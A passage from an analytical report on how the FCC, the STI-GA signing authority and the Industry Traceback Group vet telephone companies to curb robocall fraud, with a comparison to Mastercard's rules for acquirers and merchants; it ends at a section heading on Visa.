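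| June 2026 | SK Teleco | Inadequate answers to 16 tracebacks; no response to an FCC order |
| October 2026 | Digital Solutions | Suspected illegal calls not addressed; faulty filing |
| October 2026 | Mexico IP Phone | Deception |
| November 2026 | 8 | Unanswered traceback requests |

Removal can take months even when the company puts up no defence. The FCC notified Belthrough in September 2025 about calls that impersonated internet providers and financial institutions, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). Belthrough did not meaningfully respond and the calls continued. The FCC issued a preliminary order in February 2026 and the removal order in March. The FCC also cut off SK Teleco, which had carried calls impersonating Walmart, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Cuts SK Teleco’s Access to U.S. Voice Networks*. Because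 the FCC used the slower of its two blocking procedures, other companies had 30 days to stop taking SK Teleco's traffic, though they could begin after 48 hours.

Most of these companies lost access because they failed to answer. According to an earlier FCC order, two of the eight that the FCC removed in November 2026 had certified in 2023 that they would respond to traceback requests. *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations* (Keith, 2026) describes a mixed case in which the company had neither dealt with suspected illegal calls nor corrected its filing.

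The FCC can easily prove that a company ignored a request. To prove that the company knew its customer was a criminal, it would need evidence of what the company's staff saw and thought. In 2023 the FCC declined to punish companies that "knew or should have known" that a call was illegal, because it considered the standard unrealistic and feared disrupting the market. It is now asking whether to reconsider. Until it does, a careless company that answers every request within 24 hours is much safer from punishment than one that ignores them, even if both carry the same calls.

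### Two vague duties and two proposed fines

Companies on the register have two vetting duties. The know-your-customer rule requires "affirmative, effective measures" from companies that serve callers. The know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) rule requires a company that accepts calls from another provider to take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that provider is not using it to carry "a high volume of illegal traffic". Neither rule lists the checks a company must make, and the KYUP rule gives no figure for a high volume.

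The FCC left the wording open so that companies could adapt as criminals changed their methods, but it now wants more detail. It proposed customer checks in April 2026 and rules on upstream providers in May. The May proposals would require a company to gather detailed information from any firm whose calls it takes, verify that information, check the firm's compliance with FCC rules, monitor its traffic, and refuse or disconnect it if it is a likely source of illegal calls. The base fine for a failure would be $2,500 per call. In support of these proposals, the FCC quotes a warning from Transaction Network Services, a company that analyses call traffic, that criminals "will exploit call origination points with the weakest protections", which is Premise 2.

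The plans that companies upload to the register need only meet a "reasonable steps" standard. In July the FCC called this standard "too lax", said it lets companies "skate by", and proposed to require "affirmative, effective measures" there as well. That phrase is stricter but hardly clearer, since Telnyx disputes its meaning.

The FCC's February 2025 notice to Telnyx proposed the agency's first penalty under the customer rule, according to *FCC Proposes First of its Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider* (2025). The proposed penalty was $4,492,500, or $2,500 for each of 1,797 calls. The FCC called the two accounts behind the calls the "MarioCop Accounts", after their email addresses, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. The law firm HWG told its clients that a provider may not take a customer's details at face value, and that quick detection and blocking will not excuse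 poor checks at the start.

Telnyx (2025) first replied that the FCC had misread the standard that applied to the industry. In its formal response, Telnyx argued that it had met or exceeded the rule and that the FCC had punished it without fair notice and in breach of the Constitution. The objection about notice has some force, because fourteen months after proposing the fine, the FCC was consulting on which details a company must collect and how to verify them. It would hardly need to do that if the rule already made this plain. But the rule does mention "knowing its customers", and a company that accepts a false name and address without checking either does not know its customer in any ordinary sense.

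The National Law Review reported that by December 2025 the FCC had cited the still unresolved notice as an example of action "against bad actors", and that Telnyx objected that nobody had made a finding against it. Telnyx (2026) was still contesting the notice in a February 2026 brief to the Supreme Court. Meanwhile, Communications Daily's *Telnyx* (2025) reported that the industry's traceback group had readmitted the company, which Telnyx said was on the FCC's recommendation.

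By the earlier arithmetic, even a small chance of paying such a fine outweighs the profit from a doubtful customer, provided that the FCC can collect. The FCC can propose a fine, but an unwilling company pays only after a court orders it to. Commissioner Nathan Simington dissented from the Telnyx notice because he thought a recent Supreme Court decision on agency penalties barred him from voting for it.

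The second case concerns the duty to refuse calls from providers missing from the register. The FCC's *Voxbeam Telecommunications Inc* (2026), a notice of 2 April, proposed a $4.5 million fine against a company that had apparently brought foreign calls displaying US numbers into the country from such a provider. This fine, too, is only a proposal. Roth Jackson's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Gateway Provider* (2026) describes the traffic as scam calls.

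Voxbeam's alleged offence leaves much less room for argument than Telnyx's, because it depends on whether the foreign company was on the register on the day of the call. A carrier can check this with software for next to nothing, and the FCC can prove a breach from the call records and the register's history. Premise 3, that lax vetting is hard to see, therefore barely applies. However, the rule does not say how often a carrier must check the register, and the FCC now proposes to set a minimum frequency.

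This rule is clear because it is easy to check whether a company is listed. But that check doesn't establish whether the company deserves to be listed, which matters more. If Voxbeam's foreign supplier had filled in the form, the same calls could have arrived without breaking this rule.

### Coming back under another name

The operator in the Indiana messages planned to close one company and reopen as another. The FCC has found similar arrangements elsewhere. In 2023 it linked One Owl Telecom to two companies that had already received cease-and-desist letters. The three had different corporate names but shared staff, internet addresses and customers.

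Other filings use someone else's identity. The FCC removed Chase Tech because its filing contained extensive personal information about someone who had nothing to do with the company. Mexico IP Phone was accused of submitting a forged authorisation to the body that assigns telephone numbers. *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations* (D'Attaray, 2026) reports that the FCC barred the company in October 2026. The FCC is also investigating whether some people create "dummy" filings for companies that do no business. The owner of a removed company could use a spare filing to resume calling at once under another name.

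Copied plans can help find such networks. Two supposedly unrelated companies that describe their precautions in identical words may have the same owner, though they may also have hired the same consultant. Numeracle, a caller identity company, has shown the FCC how AI can compare plans and expose links between filers. The FCC wants tools that flag identical plans, addresses, telephone numbers, owners and consultants.

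The FCC's July 2026 proposals would move much of this checking to the point of entry. A filing would not count as appearing in the register until the FCC had accepted and published it, and staff could reject it or hold it for review if it seemed to come from a company they had removed. The FCC recognises that this could wrongly flag honest newcomers that have a similar name to a removed firm, or share its office building or supplier. Matching strictly on owners or registration numbers would flag fewer of them, but a criminal can avoid a match by putting a relative's name on the form.

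The agency is also considering requiring a company to obtain a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a set sum if the company does not. The bank would investigate the company first, the FCC would have money to collect if a court upheld a fine, and an owner who wanted to start again would need a second letter. This would address the problem in the earlier calculation, where a company with $60,000 in the bank could lose no more than that. The FCC has not chosen an amount. It once set a bond of $500,000 for satellite operators, a sum that would exclude many small but honest telephone companies.

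The FCC asks whether to spare established firms by waiving the letter for companies that have operated for three years. A waiver would make old companies valuable to criminals. Someone with a three-year-old dummy filing could use it to avoid the bank's investigation, or sell it to someone else for that purpose.

None of these proposals had become a rule when 49 attorneys general filed comments on them on 9 November 2026. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) lists their requests, including full vetting before a company appears on the register, evidence that it is solvent, and public access to old filings. Ten days later the FCC adopted new robocall rules, but these concern telephone numbers. According to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*, internet telephone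 companies, including existing holders, need new national security certifications to obtain numbers directly. Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*, reports that the vote bars several Chinese telecommunications companies from obtaining numbers this way. A company can still carry calls without holding numbers, so the register remains the main control on admission.

### Operation Robocall Roundup and the large carriers

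State governments have also tried to add pressure. In August 2025, after the FCC removed the first 185 companies, a bipartisan group of 51 attorneys general launched Operation Robocall Roundup and sent warning letters to 37 mostly obscure telephone companies. The letters accused them of ignoring traceback requests, failing to file properly or lacking a plan against robocalls. The FCC had already removed seven of the 37.

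By the attorneys general's own count, 13 of the 37 companies were eventually removed from the register and 19 stopped appearing in tracebacks. The two groups may overlap, and the FCC removed seven companies before the attorneys general sent their letters, so the letters did not cause those removals. A company may have stopped appearing in tracebacks because it dropped its worst customers, or because its owner moved them to another company. In late October 2026, 14 months after the letters went out, the FCC ordered six of the 37 to fix their robocall protections or risk losing access to the network.

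In a second phase the attorneys general turned to four of the country's largest intermediate carriers, which relay calls between other telephone companies. A small firm that serves fraudsters depends on such carriers because it has no direct lines to most of the people it wants to call. The carrier earns money on the traffic, never deals with the caller or the victim, and can defend itself by pointing out that the small firm was on the register. The register may weaken vetting if carriers treat a listing as proof that someone has examined the company.

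Premises 1 and 2 both apply to such a carrier. Removal is a credible threat to a firm like Belthrough, but the FCC could hardly remove one of the largest intermediate carriers without cutting off many lawful calls. It has already reinstated much smaller companies to avoid disruption, and none of the companies it removed for conduct is a major American carrier. The enforcer's reluctance in Premise 4 therefore grows with the size of the offender, even though the FCC sells no telephone service and loses no revenue by removing anyone.

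Fines suit large carriers better, and at $2,500 per call the proposed penalty would rise with the volume of illegal traffic. A large carrier is also well placed to stop fraud because it handles calls from many small companies and can notice when one suddenly sends thousands of very short calls. If the biggest carriers all refused a suspicious firm, it would have few routes left. Their conduct therefore affects how well the system works more than removing another hundred small companies would.

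### Calls and losses since the register opened

National figures give little sign that the register has cut fraud. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 50.5 billion robocalls in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. These totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders. The Federal Trade Commission, which collects fraud reports, recorded $692 million in losses to scams that began with a phone call in 2021 and $948 million in 2024. But complaints to the commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half over the same period.

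The indicators measure different things. Complaints can fall because people have stopped answering unknown numbers or stopped reporting unwanted calls. Losses can rise while the number of calls stays level if each successful fraud takes more money. Robocall totals also miss part of the harm. The FCC cites a survey in which scammers often first reached their victims by other means and then continued by telephone, sometimes dialling by hand.

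All of these figures predate the removals of August 2025, so they cannot be used to judge the effect of mass removal. They cover the register's first three years, when it was easy to join and the FCC removed few companies, and total robocalls did not fall in that time. The evidence supports at most a narrower claim, that the register has let the FCC cut particular companies off from the network within days of an order, which would otherwise require lengthier proceedings.

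It is unknown whether the callers behind those companies stayed off the network. Removed filings currently disappear from public view, but the FCC is considering whether to keep them visible with a "removed" label. Researchers could then compare their owners, addresses and plans with those of later entrants and count how many came back.

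## Call signing and traceback: vetting run by the telephone industry itself

The FCC runs the register, but two telephone industry consortia run the schemes for signing and tracing calls. These consortia show what competitors will do to one another when they make the decisions themselves.

Signing is a response to spoofing, in which a caller makes a false number appear on the recipient's screen. The 2019 law made the technical standards for signing, called STIR/SHAKEN, compulsory.

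### From token to signature

A company that wants to sign calls first applies for a token, a credential showing that it may take part. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA) sets the conditions, and a contractor called iconectiv checks that applicants meet them. The FCC lists three conditions: a current revenue form on file with the agency, an identifying code for telephone companies, and a listing in the Robocall Mitigation Database. The company then takes its token to one of the 11 firms approved (as of April 2026) as certification authorities, which issue digital certificates. A certificate lasts at most three years and sometimes only seven days. The company must show its token again to renew the certificate, so a company that loses its token cannot sign calls after its certificate expires.

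When a customer places a call, their phone company attaches a short record containing the caller's number, the company's identity and an attestation of A, B or C, and signs the record with a secret key. The company that delivers the call uses a matching public key to check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it. This works only on networks that carry calls as internet traffic.

| Level | Did the company put the call onto the network? | Can it identify the customer, with whom it deals directly? | Has it verified the customer's right to the number? |
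|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Any call that does not qualify for A or B, such as one passed on from abroad | | |

A phone company that signs a call with an A attestation confirms only the caller's identity and right to use the number. A scammer who rents a number in his own name and calls from it therefore qualifies for an A.

### Why sellers give too many As

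Delivering companies feed the attestation into software that decides whether to block a call or label it as likely spam, so callers want an A. Convo, which relays calls for deaf people, told the FCC it feared its users' calls would get a C and other companies would then block them. The FCC has also proposed that phones indicate an A only when they also show the caller's verified identity, which would make an A even more valuable to callers who want to appear trustworthy.

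Suppose a bulk caller brings a list of numbers obtained from another company. A careful seller that cannot confirm his right to use them must give his calls a B, so he moves to a careless seller that gives them an A. The careless seller earns the revenue, while the people who trust the calls lose their savings and every honest company's A loses some of its value. Premises 1 and 2 both hold. Numeracle told the FCC that carriers are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity".

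Confusion may explain part of the problem. A seller may not know whether a customer has the right to a number that another company assigned. If it sells through a reseller, it may not know who the caller is. When Lingo Telecom carried the calls imitating President Biden, it gave 3,978 of them an A rating. According to the FCC's 2024 order, it did so only because its customer had certified a right to the numbers. That was a poor check, but the industry's standards did not clearly forbid relying on it.

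The FCC has not settled on one explanation for improper attestations. In its May 2026 proposal, it calls vague criteria the "primary cause" and, a paragraph later, calls dishonest companies the "main driver".

### How often an A is wrong

Numeracle told the FCC in October 2025 that 93.4 per cent of robocall traffic from the most prolific robocall signers carried an A. TransUnion, a credit bureau that also sells caller identification, put the share at 89.4 per cent for the ten companies that originate the most robocalls. These figures are weak evidence of false attestation, because many robocalls are lawful and come from the caller's own number, in which case an A is correct. Numeracle's figure of 48 per cent for illegal calls is better evidence, but some of those A's may also be correct, since a criminal may hold the number he calls from.

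The American Bankers Association's sample avoids the problem. In comments on an October 2025 FCC proposal, the association reported 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. Every A was false, because the caller had no right to the number, but a B could have been accurate, and the published total combines the two. The banks want stricter rules for telephone companies, but unlike Numeracle and TransUnion, they do not sell call security.

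Transaction Network Services (TNS) examined calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. Certain large carriers gave about 8 per cent of them an A attestation, while smaller carriers gave one to 57 per cent. No customer can have a right to an invalid number, so doubts about resellers or borrowed numbers cannot justify an A on these calls. TNS profits when carriers worry about bad calls, but that would not explain why the rate was about seven times as high among smaller carriers.

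Small carriers also sign far less. According to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), the largest carriers, among them AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, signed 85 per cent of the traffic they exchanged with one another in 2025, and 93 per cent of those signed calls had an A. Smaller carriers signed 17.5 per cent of the traffic between them. A year earlier TNS had put the figure for the largest carriers at 86 per cent, so signing among them seems to have levelled off. Some of the unsigned calls probably cross old networks that cannot carry a signature. A TNS manager also said that smaller carriers "face a fundamentally different financial calculus". Fraudsters can therefore choose among small carriers, some of which give an A too easily while others do not sign at all.

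### The authority's record of revocations

STI-GA could take the token away from a company that signs falsely. Trade associations for cable, wireless, local and internet telephone companies appoint nine of its 12 unpaid board members. AT&T and Comcast hold seats as founders, and Google holds an at-large seat. Participating companies pay for the scheme through annual fees, which range from $450 to $97,500 in 2026.

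STI-GA's *Policy Decision 003* (2026) sets out the procedure for revocation. Participating companies and regulators may file complaints, but members of the public may not, and the authority ignores anonymous complaints. The complainant must supply sample calls and the certificates used to sign them. The accused company has ten days to answer, and two-thirds of the board must agree on the outcome, which may be probation instead of revocation. The content of the calls "will not be a determining factor". A complaint showing that a company signed fraudulent calls would therefore fail if the company had given each call the correct attestation.

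In May 2026 the FCC reported that the authority had told FCC staff it had permanently revoked tokens on its own initiative only from companies that failed to pay their fees or failed to supply the revenue data used to calculate them. To the FCC's knowledge, the authority had not suspended or removed any certification authority. The FCC acknowledged that the authority had revoked tokens after FCC enforcement actions, and that some companies accused of false attestation had corrected their conduct and kept or regained their tokens. But the FCC concluded that the authority "may be too forgiving".

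STI-GA's *Comments of the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority*, filed in August 2026, call the finding "not accurate". The authority said that state attorneys general had brought it eight cases over eight years. It permanently revoked one company's token. It suspended a second company, then made the revocation permanent after the FCC acted against that company during its probation. The other six companies found and fixed the faults in their signing. The authority also said it had investigated every complaint it received.

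The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the FCC referred only to what the authority did "of its own accord", and the authority's eight cases all came from outside. Even by its own count, the authority has imposed two permanent revocations for misconduct in a scheme that now has more than 2,200 companies, and it waited for the FCC before imposing one of them.

The STI-GA board is much stricter about money than about false A attestations. In its report on 2025, STI-GA counts 99 tokens revoked for unpaid fees and 99 for missing revenue data, a total of 198 in a scheme of about 1,900 companies. Sixty of the companies that lost tokens later paid or filed and got them back. So the board is not generally reluctant to exclude competitors. An unpaid invoice can be confirmed from records without any judgement, and the other members have to make up the shortfall, whereas a false A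 attestation has to be investigated and mostly harms people who have no seat on the board.

The authority's best argument on conduct is that six of eight companies corrected the problem. Correcting a company that misunderstood the rules is better than expelling it. But a company that signed falsely on purpose can make the same correction after a complaint and keep what it earned before then. With about one investigation a year, and no penalty for a first offence that the company corrects, the expected penalty for a false A attestation is close to zero. The authority has not published what happened to the six companies afterwards. Their later conduct would help to show whether they had misunderstood the rules or signed falsely on purpose.

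The authority also vets some kinds of applicants more strictly than others. Several firms applied to become certification authorities in 2025, and none passed what the authority calls a "rigorous review". That same year it admitted more than 550 new telephone companies, which had to meet only the three conditions described earlier. Most of them joined after an FCC order required companies to sign calls with their own certificates instead of using someone else's.

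A conflict-of-interest policy that the authority published in August 2025 has a similar gap. It covers links between the contractor that checks applications and the companies it checks, but not a certification authority that issues certificates to a telephone company under the same ownership. The FCC worries that such a certification authority might be lenient with its affiliates. STI-GA replied that it had considered the question and found no need for a rule, and that it had never received a complaint about a telephone company affiliated with a certification authority.

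STI-GA says it took action against one certification authority that had clearly broken its certificate policy. It also points out that these authorities never see a call and so cannot know how a customer uses a certificate. FCC staff have heard that a few authorities issue a disproportionate share of the certificates used for false attestations, but the FCC described this evidence as anecdotal and asked for better evidence.

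### Who is supposed to do the vetting

STI-GA's broader defence is that it was designed to apply objective rules for tokens and certificates, not to police robocalls. It considers vetting the FCC's job, to be done when companies join the register. When the FCC orders a company off the register, STI-GA revokes its token in about ten business days.

This division of labour has been weak because the authority admits companies partly on the basis of their being on the register, which for years accepted anyone who filled in the form. The FCC is now asking whether a carrier that accepts calls from a token holder should be free from some of the duty to check that company. Unless one of the gatekeepers starts to check companies closely, the carrier would be relying on a token granted partly on the basis of a register entry that the company wrote about itself.

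The defence is also weaker for false attestation than for robocalls in general, because the industry wrote the attestation rule into its own contract. Every company that receives a token signs an agreement not to give calls an attestation they do not qualify for, and the agreement allows revocation "immediately upon indication" of a breach.

STI-GA gives a practical reason for using that power sparingly. A signature identifies the company that put a call on the network, so a company that can no longer sign becomes harder to trace, because at present its calls can still travel unsigned. The FCC proposes to bar companies from accepting unsigned internet calls. Losing a token would then come close to expulsion from the industry, and a board of competitors would be even more reluctant to order it.

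### Tracing a call, one company at a time

The Industry Traceback Group has produced many more results. USTelecom, a trade association, leads it. The law provides for a single registered consortium, so the FCC (2026) invites rival bodies to apply for the group's official role.

A call may pass through four or more companies, and each knows only which company handed it the call. Suppose a woman answers a call that displays her bank's number, and a man asks for her password. The bank reports the call. The Industry Traceback Group checks the evidence of fraud, then sends the numbers, date and time through an online portal to the woman's telephone company, which has 24 hours to check its records and name the company that handed it the call. That company gets the same question, and so on until one replies that the caller was its own customer. The group's *U.S.–ASEAN Regional Traceback Workshop*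 sums up the method as one question, "Who handed this call to you?" The FCC told Congress that one trace took less than a day and would otherwise have needed at least four subpoenas and two to three months.

Industry Traceback Group (2025) reported these results to the FCC.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Tracebacks of live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
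| Companies identified | 699 | 714 |
| New companies among them | 270 | 275 |
| Companies that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
| Average number of steps | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Completed tracebacks that led to a warning or disconnection for the caller | 84% | 69% |
| Subpoenas and similar demands received | 198 | 330 |

Compliance with the duty to answer is good. In 2024, about one in nine identified companies ignored three or more requests, a slightly smaller share than in 2023.

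What happens to the caller is less clear. The fall from 84 to 69 per cent may reflect an unusual 2023 rather than weaker discipline, since Rupy (2026), in *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy*, cites a figure of nearly 70 per cent for 2022. The percentage also combines callers who lost their service with callers who were warned and kept it, and it relies on the companies' own reports. In about 7 per cent of completed traces in 2024, the company said that criminals had broken into an honest customer's account.

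In 2025 the group found an average of 30 or more new companies a month, up from about 23 in 2024. Most had given a United States location in their filings on the register, according to *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a summary by TransNexus, which makes call-security software. Fewer than a tenth of traces ended abroad, down from about half in 2020, though the group takes each company's word for where it is.

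Displacement would produce a steady supply of new companies, as refused callers move to firms with no history or set up their own. Wider tracing would too, because a company counts as new when a trace first reaches it, even if it has operated for years. The group traced more than twice as many live scam calls in 2024 as in 2023, and those calls may travel by different routes. Counting how many new companies share owners or customers with companies from earlier traces would help separate the two explanations, but the group has not published such a count.

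Signatures make calls easier to trace, and tracing also exposes false signatures. In 2025 the originating company had signed the call in 65 per cent of traces. In about 75 traces a spoofed number had been given an A, and in about 45 a spoofed call with an A came from a hacked calling platform, so the signing company may have vetted its customer properly. In roughly 1,000 traces a company further along the route had added the A or B, although only the originating company can know the caller. A few companies signed with certificates that had already been revoked.

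Criminals have adapted to tracing. Some pose as a legitimate telephone company by using a similar web address, so that the trace ends at an innocent firm. Others claim they cannot find the call in their records. The group now places responsibility on the company that named the impostor or the uncooperative supplier, which gives every carrier a reason to find out who its suppliers are.

Tracing seems to have raised some fraudsters' costs. They have moved to SIM boxes, devices full of mobile phone cards that make bulk calls look like calls from ordinary mobiles and bypass signature checks. The traceback group understands that SIM boxes are a more expensive way to call, and thinks fraudsters may have switched because their other calls had stopped getting through. The group and the major wireless carriers have formed a task force against SIM boxes, and USTelecom reports that illegal calls from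 the devices have declined.

### Naming a supplier and keeping its traffic

Telephone companies that would not vote to expel a rival will tell the traceback group within a day that the rival handed them a fraudulent call. They do so partly because the FCC cuts off companies that stay silent. Answering is easy too, since it takes one call record and reveals nothing about a company's customers or prices. A reply also diverts suspicion from the company by showing that the call came from somebody else.

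Cutting off a supplier costs more, as Premises 1 and 2 predict. The carrier loses the revenue from all of that supplier's calls, including lawful ones, and may face a lawsuit, while the supplier can turn to another carrier. Carriers that act together risk breaking antitrust law. STI-GA cites that risk as a reason to treat permanent revocation as a last resort. It also fears that companies would use complaints to harm their competitors.

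The traceback group does apply some pressure. USTelecom's *For Providers* warns that a company can be labeled "non-cooperative" for failing to take reasonable steps to stop illegal calls it has learned about, even if it answers every request. But the label has an effect only if other companies choose to act on it.

SK Teleco's case suggests that they often do not. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that traces had repeatedly alerted the carriers taking SK Teleco's calls to its part in scam robocalls, but they kept accepting its traffic. These carriers had the information that is missing under Premise 3, but they had no reason to use it until the FCC ordered them to stop taking the calls.

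The same pattern appears higher up the network. In late 2025, a group of state attorneys general wrote to Bandwidth, a large wholesale carrier. According to the letter, which the Maryland Attorney General published, Bandwidth had received at least 2,319 traceback notices since August 2022, all after the attorneys general first raised concerns about its traffic. Even a careful carrier of that size will receive many notices, and a notice does not prove fault, but suspect calls were still passing through Bandwidth's network after more than three years of notices.

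Government orders based on call traces can work quickly. In 2021 one campaign selling car warranties made more than 5 billion robocalls in three months. Rupy told Congress that when the FCC ordered every American telephone company to act against the calls, they fell by 80 per cent within 24 hours. The people behind the campaign may have turned to other frauds afterwards, but the carriers could evidently stop most of the calls in a day and had not done so while each was free to decide for itself.

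In May 2026 the FCC proposed that STI-GA act more like an enforcer. The authority would vet applicants as thoroughly as carriers must vet their suppliers, reject companies that seem unlikely to follow the rules, exchange information with the traceback group and report on its enforcement every quarter. In September, 49 attorneys general supported stricter checks on suppliers and closer scrutiny of signing, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Strengthen ‘Know Your Upstream Provider’* (2026). The FCC has separately proposed a scorecard of how well each company deals with robocalls, according to Keith's *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance* (2026). If the scores were public, honest business customers could avoid the worst companies, and careless vetting would start to cost sellers money.

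STI-GA agrees to work more closely with the traceback group and is open to suitable quarterly reports. It rejects most of the FCC's other proposals and argues that Congress never gave the agency power over it. It says that judging whether a competitor is "unlikely to comply" would be speculation, and that vetting more than 2,200 companies would take well over the six months the FCC allows. If the FCC insists, STI-GA wants it to state that STI-GA's board members and their employers are immune from antitrust claims. STI-GA also doubts that the companies and associations on its board would still want to take part, given the risk and the workload.

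## Payment card networks: making the acquirer pay for its merchants

Visa and Mastercard can fine a careless acquirer and take the money from its account, without the court order the FCC needs or the board vote STI-GA needs.

### From the shopper's card to the seller's account

Suppose a woman buys vitamins from a website. The shop passes her card number and the price to its acquirer, which sends a request across the card network to the issuing bank, which gave her the card. If the issuing bank approves, it sends the money to the acquirer within a day or so, and the acquirer pays the shop. Other firms often stand between the shop and the acquirer, as McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless*. A sales agent may have recruited the shop. A payment facilitator may have signed it up alongside many other small shops under a single contract with the acquirer, an arrangement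 that creates the same difficulty as a reseller of telephone service.

If the vitamins never arrive, the woman can ask her bank to reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. The acquirer has to return the money and then recover it from the shop. Cardholders can dispute a payment many months after making it, and if the shop has disappeared by then, the acquirer bears the loss. Acquirers protect themselves by charging risky merchants more and withholding part of their takings. An ordinary shop might pay under 2 per cent of each sale, while a firm that specialises in high-risk merchants might charge 10 per cent or more. Acquirers commonly withhold 10 per cent of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days.

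Chargebacks undermine Premise 1's claim that the harm of accepting a bad customer falls on others. An acquirer may have to repay a fraudulent merchant's victims, whereas a telephone company does not have to repay the victims of a fraudster it accepts. But this protection depends on buyers complaining, and a buyer who knowingly orders pirated software at a tenth of the usual price, and receives it, has nothing to dispute. The software's maker bears the loss, so the acquirer has no reason to refuse such a merchant unless the network penalises the acquirer for accepting it.

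The network is also better placed than an industry board to impose penalties. It does not sell accounts to merchants, so it does not compete with the firms it fines. If it expels an acquirer, that acquirer's honest merchants can move to another one and keep taking the same cards. Its other main customers, the issuing banks, benefit from strictness because they have to deal with angry cardholders. These facts weaken Premise 4, that the enforcer is reluctant.

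But the network earns fees on the sales it carries, including illegal ones, and large acquirers bring it many sales. When McCoy's group proposed in 2011 that cutting off spammers' banking might stop them, it knew of few concerted attempts to cut it off. Enforcement grew after brand owners and payment companies negotiated with the White House's coordinator for intellectual property. The networks already had contractual power over acquirers and used it more vigorously once outsiders demanded it.

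### Mastercard's rules for admitting merchants

Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) is far more specific than the FCC's customer rule. An acquirer must verify what it learns about a merchant and its main owners, confirm that the business is legal, give it an accurate category code and check it against a shared list of terminated merchants. Mastercard can audit the acquirer's records, which may include photographs of the premises and invoices from the merchant's suppliers. If the acquirer does not correct its failings within 30 days, Mastercard can charge it up to $100,000 for each further 30 days, capped at $500,000 in any 12 months. Because the audit relies on the acquirer's own files, it will catch a missing check more easily than one done carelessly.

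Acquirers must register some kinds of merchant separately, including online pharmacies, gambling sites, cryptocurrency sellers and firms that sell automatically renewing subscriptions. An officer of the acquirer must certify that it investigated the merchant diligently. An acquirer that skips registration faces a charge of up to $10,000, then monthly charges that reach $25,000 if it still does not comply. The annual registration fee rose from $500 to $1,000 per merchant in May 2026, according to CardTraq (2026). Mastercard (2026) also introduced a licence fee for high-risk acquirers and, from June, fees on the volume and number of these merchants' transactions. These fees discourage acquirers from accepting risky merchants carelessly. They also give Mastercard a growing income from risky but permitted trades, and so a reason to keep those merchants on the network.

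A separate programme covers illegal sales and "brand-damaging" ones, which can include some lawful sales. An acquirer that processes them may owe $200,000 for each merchant. If it can show that the activity began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice, it may owe $2,500 a day instead. A 1 per cent chance of the full charge would, in expectation, cancel a profit of $2,000.

However, Mastercard often reduces this charge by an amount that depends partly on whether the acquirer uses an approved monitoring company to look for violations.

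| What happened | Charge if the acquirer follows the monitoring programme | Charge if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The acquirer or its monitor found the sales, and they stopped before Mastercard noticed | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mastercard found the sales, and they stopped within two business days | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Mastercard found the sales, and they continued for longer | $200,000 | $200,000 |

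These are the sums after the maximum reduction from a $200,000 charge, and Mastercard decides in each case whether to grant it. Contrary to Premise 3, the scheme makes lax vetting easier to see, because an acquirer has a financial reason to search for its own bad merchants. But the acquirer chooses and pays the monitoring company, as the Gujarat factories chose and paid their auditors. Mastercard approves the monitor, and the monitor must explain any violation it missed, which offers some protection against a monitor that prefers to find nothing.

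An acquirer can also make the merchant pay the penalty. Suppose an illegal pharmacy takes $100,000 a month by card and its acquirer withholds 10 per cent of each payment for six months. After the first six months, the acquirer always holds $60,000 of the pharmacy's money, which is more than the reduced charge of $50,000. McCoy and colleagues confirm that acquirers use withheld money to cover fines. An acquirer that collects high fees, withholds enough money and drops the merchant promptly when Mastercard contacts it could therefore profit even if it expected to be caught. The fine deters such an acquirer only if Mastercard refuses the reduction or threatens the acquirer's access to the network.

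### The list of terminated merchants

Mastercard runs a database called MATCH (Mastercard Alert To Control High-risk Merchants), recently renamed MATCH Pro, which acquirers must consult before they sign a merchant. When an acquirer and a merchant stop working together, the acquirer must add the merchant within five calendar days if it has reason to believe that a listed ground applies, even if the merchant chose to leave. The grounds include illegal sales, identity theft, insolvency and excessive chargebacks, defined as more than 1.5 per cent of sales over a set period and at least $5,000 in total. The entry lasts five years.

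The database holds details of up to five owners for each merchant. It searches for shared addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses and tax numbers, and for names that sound alike, so a search for "Easy" also finds "EZ". If an acquirer searches for a merchant and another acquirer lists that merchant within a year, the first acquirer receives an alert. A search can also show that another firm has looked up the same merchant in the past year. The operator in the Indiana messages would have found it harder to reopen under another name in this system, since a reused telephone number or address would produce a match, although a relative with a new address and telephone number would still avoid one.

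Mastercard's rules explicitly allow an acquirer to sign a merchant on the MATCH list, though it must first check whether the match is genuine. According to The Green Sheet's *Mastercard Alert to Control High Risk Merchants (MATCH) Pro*, many acquirers refuse every listed merchant regardless of the reason, inevitably including some that were listed unfairly. Those that accept listed merchants charge them much more. The list therefore has much of the effect of a ban, probably because an acquirer that signs a listed merchant risks having to pay that merchant's chargebacks. The same list would have much less effect in telephone service, where providers carry no such liability.

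An acquirer also has a reason to report bad merchants, even though its competitors benefit from the warning. If it drops a fraudulent merchant without reporting it, and a rival then signs the merchant and loses money, the rival can bring a case under Mastercard's rules. Mastercard may decide against the acquirer that failed to report. An acquirer may also have to pay $5,000 each time it signs a merchant without first searching the list. In the telephone industry, a carrier that receives fraudulent calls from a competitor has no comparable claim against a provider that earlier cut off the same caller without warning anyone.

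### What an acquirer owes Visa in a bad month

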